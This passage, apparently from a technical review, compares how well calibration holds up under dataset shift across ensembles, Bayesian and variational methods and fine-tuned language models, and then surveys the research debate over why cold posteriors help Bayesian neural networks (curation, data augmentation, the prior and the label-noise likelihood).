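Artificial distortions may not resemble the shifts that matter in practice, so Seligmann and colleagues used six datasets with shifts from real applications, including wildlife photographs, satellite images and online comments. In five of the six tasks, they took a network that had already learned a similar task and trained it further, which is called *fine-tuning*. Combining several models generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a clear margin. It failed for large language models, where a variational method applied to the last layer was the most accurate and another Bayesian approximation was the best calibrated. A likely reason is that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model start with the same weights and stay similar, so their predictions differ little.

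A 2026 experiment fits that explanation. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on multiple-choice science questions, then tested it on college chemistry and physics. All the methods trained only a small set of added weights and left the pretrained ones unchanged.

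| Method | ECE, familiar questions | ECE, chemistry | ECE, physics | Log loss, chemistry | Log loss, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.8 | 32.5 | 38.4 | 1.91 | 2.25 |
| Dropout | 9.8 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 1.91 | 2.02 |
| Ensemble | 8.2 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Laplace | 8.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| Variational (BLoB) | 3.4 | 14.8 | 12.3 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Variational (DALorRA) | 3.1 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

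The Laplace method fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. Zhang and colleagues' own method, DALorRA, is about level with the two older Bayesian methods under the large shift. All three beat the ensemble, which reverses the 2019 order. But giving each of the four options 25% on every question would produce a log loss of 1.39. The ensemble did slightly worse than that, and the Bayesian methods did only a little better. On the familiar questions, the Laplace method also had a higher log loss than ordinary fine-tuning, 0.94 compared with 0.61.

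Ensembles have kept their advantage in image classification. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner or of the stain on tissue samples. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, and combining models fine-tuned from different pretrained starting points gave the best results. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better on shifted data, while applying it afterwards usually worked better on unshifted data.

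The 2019 finding that calibration always worsens with shift has not held for newer image models. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three of them (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are underconfident on familiar ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4 points, compared with 3.8 for an older, less accurate model. As distortion increased, accuracy fell towards the stated confidence and the calibration error shrank. This is partly luck, because the models' initial underconfidence offset the overconfidence that distortion causes. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence on familiar pictures and cut ConvNeXt's error to 1.6 points. But with no underconfidence left to offset the effect of distortion, EVA's error at the highest distortion was 3.4 points higher than without scaling.

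### Choosing a model from its familiar results

Engineers usually choose a model by its results on clean test data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well those results predict calibration under shift. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, for four sets of aerial and satellite images. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy had fallen from 84% to 34%, and the ranking of the encoders by calibration was almost unrelated to their ranking on clean images, with little more than half of all pairs keeping their order.

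Temperature scaling had almost no effect at that grade. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, the calibration error was 40.0 points without it and 40.3 with it. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat, but they shared one encoder, so their predictions could differ less than those of whole networks trained separately. A Bayesian classifier based on a distribution over functions roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

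One common use of uncertainty is to pass doubtful cases to a person. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) includes a test of this, in which a model trained on eye scans from the United States is tested on scans from India, and the scans with the least certain predictions are referred to an expert. Lehmann and colleagues tried the same idea on their satellite images by setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. This raised accuracy on the remaining clean images, but the gain shrank to about zero as the corruption increased, because many wrong predictions had high confidence.

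Similar problems appear in models that handle several kinds of input. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, gave ten models video, sound and text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and then replaced one or more of these inputs with material about something else. When all three were replaced, human annotators judged that declining to answer was right about 98% of the time, but the models' average confidence still ranged from about 60% to 100%. Asking Google's Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the intact material from 90% to 96%, but reduced how often it correctly declined to answer when all three inputs were replaced from 81% to 51%.

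## The 2020 finding against the Bayes posterior in neural networks, and the replies

The Bayesian methods in the 2019 comparison only roughly approximate a posterior over network weights, so their mixed results left open whether the posterior itself would predict well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), with Nowozin as the last of ten authors, tried to find out in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* by sampling from the posterior as accurately as they could. The posterior's predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way, but they improved when the team sharpened the posterior, which Bayes' rule does not allow. The team asks what use a more accurate approximation would be if the true posterior is poor.

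### Sharpening a posterior with a temperature

The team worked with *tempered posteriors*, which have the form

p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T), where U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ)

The sum runs over the training examples, with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ. U, called the energy, is low for weights θ that fit the labels well and have high prior probability. T is a temperature, as in simulated annealing. At T = 1 the formula gives the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it gives a *cold posterior*, which concentrates on the weights with the lowest energy. As T approaches zero, only those weights are left, so there is nothing to average.

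Estimating the mean of a normal distribution shows what cooling does. If ten measurements with a known standard deviation of 1 have an average of m, and the prior for the unknown mean μ is flat, then the energy is 10(μ − m)²/2 plus a constant, and the posterior variance is 1/10. Dividing the energy by T = 0.1 gives 100(μ − m)²/2, apart from a constant, and a variance of 1/100. A hundred measurements with the same average would give the same posterior, so cooling counts each measurement ten times. The 95% interval for μ shrinks from m ± 0.62 to m ± 0.20 without any new data. If the prior isn't flat, cooling sharpens it too.

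Cooling a posterior can change accuracy because it changes which networks contribute to the average, unlike the temperature scaling in the 2019 comparison, which adjusts a network's final probabilities without changing its accuracy.

If the data come from the prior and the likelihood, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average, but the networks needed temperatures below 1. Statisticians had already tempered posteriors to cope with misspecification, but they used temperatures above 1, to stop a wrong model from becoming confident too quickly.

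### The networks and their scores

One network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The other was a CNN-LSTM, a small text network trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. Every weight had a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

Ordinary training repeatedly estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short way downhill. The team's sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes similar steps but adds random noise, so the weights keep wandering. The image run made 1,500 passes over the training data. The step size shrank to zero over each cycle of 50 passes, and the team kept the network from the end of the cycle. This gave 27 networks to average, and a shorter run on text gave seven.

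At T = 1, the average of the image networks was right 88.2% of the time, with a log loss of 0.358. A single network from ordinary training, with separately tuned settings, was right 92.2% of the time, so the Bayesian average made about one and a half times as many mistakes. Below T = 0.1 the average improved sharply, and it beat the single network even at T = 0.0001. Wenzel and colleagues plotted the scores at lower temperatures but didn't list them. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later reran Wenzel's code in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). In their rerun, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% and cut log loss from 0.376 to 0.282.

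The text network had an accuracy of 82.0% and a log loss of 0.425 at T = 1, and did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Ordinary training also beat the posterior here, but it had an advantage in the comparison, because the ordinarily trained network overfitted after about ten passes and the team reported its best test score from any pass. Lowering the temperature also improved the Brier score and calibration error of both networks.

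Wenzel and colleagues found eight earlier papers on Bayesian neural networks that had used a low temperature or an equivalent setting, two of them by accident. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that worked well at T = 1.

### Testing the sampler, the likelihood and the prior

A faulty sampler was the obvious possible explanation, so the team tested it. The sampler gives every weight a velocity, and these velocities should vary in a known way if the simulation is accurate. Checks of this should fall inside their expected ranges 99% of the time. In the image network 98.9% did, and in the text network 95.4% did. The team also compared the sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more exact method that uses all the data at every step and rejects moves with too much numerical error. This test used 100 artificial examples generated from a small network drawn from the prior, so T =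 1 had to be best on average. It was best with both samplers, but agreement on networks with ten units per layer is weak evidence about a 20-layer one.

Two further tests used the full-sized networks. The best temperature stayed below 1 when the batch size changed. Extrapolating to an infinite number of sampled networks lowered the image network's log loss at T = 1 only from 0.358 to 0.341, still higher than the cooled average's loss.

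The team suspected the likelihood because of two common training tricks. *Data augmentation* randomly flips or crops a picture each time the network trains on it, and *batch normalization* makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch. Neither fits a likelihood in which each example contributes one fixed term. When the team removed both tricks, the benefit of cooling nearly disappeared. Accuracy was 87.8% at the best low temperature and 87.1% at T = 1, and log loss was the same to two decimal places. But the text network used neither trick and still did better when cooled, so the team concluded that the tricks probably weren't the cause.

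The prior remained as a possible cause, so the team drew random networks from it and ran them on the CIFAR-10 images. Each network put nearly all the images into the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief about a useful classifier. As a warning, they cite the Bayesian entropy estimate whose fixed prior almost determines the answer. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, which grew as networks became wider or deeper. Wenzel and colleagues blamed the prior in part and left the cause open.

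### Labels on which everyone agreed

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, blames the likelihood instead. (Laurence Aitchison is not the Aitchison of the 1975 theorem.) People who build image datasets often leave out ambiguous pictures. In his simplified model, S people label each picture independently, and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network gives "cat" probability p, the probability that all S people say "cat" is p to the power S. Using this as the likelihood is equivalent to setting T = 1/S for the likelihood and leaving the prior unchanged. With the usual normal prior, the result is a cold posterior with a different prior variance.

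This model also bears on an objection that Wenzel and colleagues raised to an earlier defence of cooling. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes them add up to less than 1. For example, probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog" add up to 0.73 once each is cubed. One can assign the missing 0.27 to an extra outcome, but Wenzel and colleagues considered it un-Bayesian to give probability to something that cannot happen. In Aitchison's model, the extra outcome is that three labellers disagree and the picture is thrown away, which happens with probability 0.27.

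He tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo, a collection of telescope pictures with about 50 volunteer labels each. He compared 12,500 random pictures with the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling cut the test error and log loss by a factor of about three on the selected pictures, but by only about 20% on the random ones. The effect almost vanished when he trained on about 50 separate human labels for each CIFAR-10 picture, and adding enough wrong labels reversed it. These experiments show that agreement among labellers can strengthen the effect, though the smaller gain on random galaxies suggests that it also has another cause.

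### Flipped and cropped pictures

Izmailov and colleagues reran the 2020 image code with and without data augmentation, keeping batch normalization in one pair of runs and replacing it in the other.

| Image network | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Replacement, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
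| Batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Replacement, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helps in both rows with augmentation and hurts in both rows without it, so for this network augmentation is clearly responsible.

They also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-sized networks, using 512 specialised chips and as much computation as tens of millions of passes of ordinary training. Without augmentation, the posterior at T = 1 was 89.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single one. This is the best evidence that a Bayesian average can do well without cooling. But all three figures are below the 92.2% that ordinary training reached with augmentation in 2020, on a somewhat larger training set, so someone who wants accurate predictions can't simply turn augmentation off.

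On the film reviews, T = 1 had the best accuracy and log loss of the six temperatures they tried. But their prior was far narrower than the 2020 one, so they had changed the prior as well as the sampler. They also ran the released 2020 code with its default settings at T = 1 and got 85.5% accuracy, well above the published result. That casts doubt on the 2020 text experiment, which was the main reason to think augmentation could not be the whole explanation.

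### Producing the effect in three ways

Nowozin also co-authored *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, in which Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) returned to the question. They found that cooling without data augmentation gave no benefit on the full CIFAR-10 dataset or on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. People had curated both datasets, so ordinary curation was not enough to produce the effect.

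They then simulated extreme curation by having copies of a trained network label the pictures and discarding any on which the copies disagreed. Cooling helped only when they filtered the test pictures the same way. This fits Aitchison's result on artificial data, where the best temperature stayed near 1 if the test included the cases on which labellers disagreed. Any gain from curation may therefore disappear in practice, since a hospital, for example, can't discard the scans its doctors disagree about.

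Turning augmentation on produced the effect on both datasets, and shrinking the dataset also produced it. The energy contains one likelihood term per example but only one prior term, so the prior matters more when there are fewer examples. On random subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images and no augmentation, cooling helped more on smaller subsets. In a toy problem where a straight line best separates two groups of points, the ordinary posterior gave a more complicated boundary than the cold one.

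Noci and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the prior. It is suggestive, but a likelihood that leads to too little confidence might also do the most harm when there are few examples to make up for it. Izmailov and colleagues found that three families of priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the film reviews, so the exact shape of the prior mattered little there.

### A wrong assumption about label noise

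Scientists fitting a curve can specify how noisy the measurements are, but the usual likelihood for classification has no such setting. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, argue that it therefore assumes far too much noise for clean benchmarks.

If every set of class probabilities for a picture is equally likely beforehand, then after one label the expected probability of the labelled class is 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. This is 18% with ten classes and 2% with 100, even though the label is almost certainly right. If cooling to T = 0.1 counts the label ten times, the figure for ten classes rises to 11/20, or 55%. Real networks share information between pictures and have a different prior over class probabilities, so these figures show only the direction of the error.

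Augmentation makes the problem worse. Training averages the log-likelihood over the altered versions of a picture, so with ten versions each one counts as a tenth of a label. In the same calculation, the expected probability for each version falls to 11%. A low temperature restores some of the lost weight. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the usual likelihood with one with an explicit setting for label noise. They report that at T = 1 the new likelihood matched or beat cooling, even with augmentation.

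These explanations are largely compatible. Curation makes labels cleaner than the likelihood assumes, and augmentation weakens each label's contribution, so in both cases the model overestimates the noise. A poor prior can make the effect worse. Noci and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Adlam and others, who found the effect in a model that overestimated the noise but whose posterior could be computed exactly. The effect can therefore occur without poor sampling, though poor sampling may have contributed to the 2020 text result.

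Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect remains without data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues call it largely an artefact of augmentation, but the results on small datasets show that it can appear without any. Researchers also disagree about what cooling means. Wenzel and colleagues treat it as a sharp departure from Bayesian principles, whereas Kapoor and colleagues see it as a more accurate way to represent how clean the labels are. Either way, the model at T = 1 was misspecified, and computing its posterior more accurately would not have corrected that.

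### Training that sees each example once

Large language models often see each piece of training text only once. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) argues that Bayesian averaging offers no advantage against overfitting or poor calibration in this setting.

A network that sees the same examples repeatedly can lower its training loss by becoming certain of their labels, even when the right answer is uncertain. If every example is new, the network cannot have memorised it, and the gradient of the loss on that example equals, on average, the gradient of the expected loss on fresh data from the same source. Bayesian averaging aims to minimise this expected loss, given the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Aitchison therefore sees no reason to spend extra computation on it, and points out that GPT-4 was well calibrated after this kind of training.

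The argument is convincing when data are plentiful, but seeing each example once is not enough by itself. For the coin that landed heads three times, a simple learner could start with any probability of heads and move it all the way to the first outcome, half the way to the second and a third of the way to the third. This is gradient descent on the squared penalty, with each toss used once. The learner ends with a probability of 1 for heads, which would give an infinite log loss on the first tail, while the Bayesian average was 0.70. Smaller steps would avoid this, but then the starting value and step size act as a prior.

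Aitchison limits his claim to data-rich training with small steps. But even a huge collection of text may mention an obscure town only once, and copied passages break the condition that each example is new. He also accepts that Bayesian methods can help when training needs several passes over the data, and notes that researchers sometimes use them after a language model's main training. The 2026 fine-tuning experiment by Zhang, Ren and colleagues, in which two variational methods improved calibration on familiar questions, is an example of this later use.

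The argument concerns expected loss on data from the training source, so it doesn't cover dataset shift. A network can minimise that loss and still be badly overconfident on other data. Accurate Bayesian averaging doesn't reliably fix this either. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on distorted pictures, using T = 1 and no augmentation throughout.

| Method | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, distorted pictures |
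|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

The most accurate approximation of the posterior was the best method on clean pictures but did no better than a single network on distorted ones. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that each sampled network fits the training data less well than an ordinarily trained one, and that averaging makes up for this on clean pictures but not on noisy ones. In a smaller test on handwritten digits with added noise, sampling at T = 0.001 restored accuracy to about the level of ordinary training.
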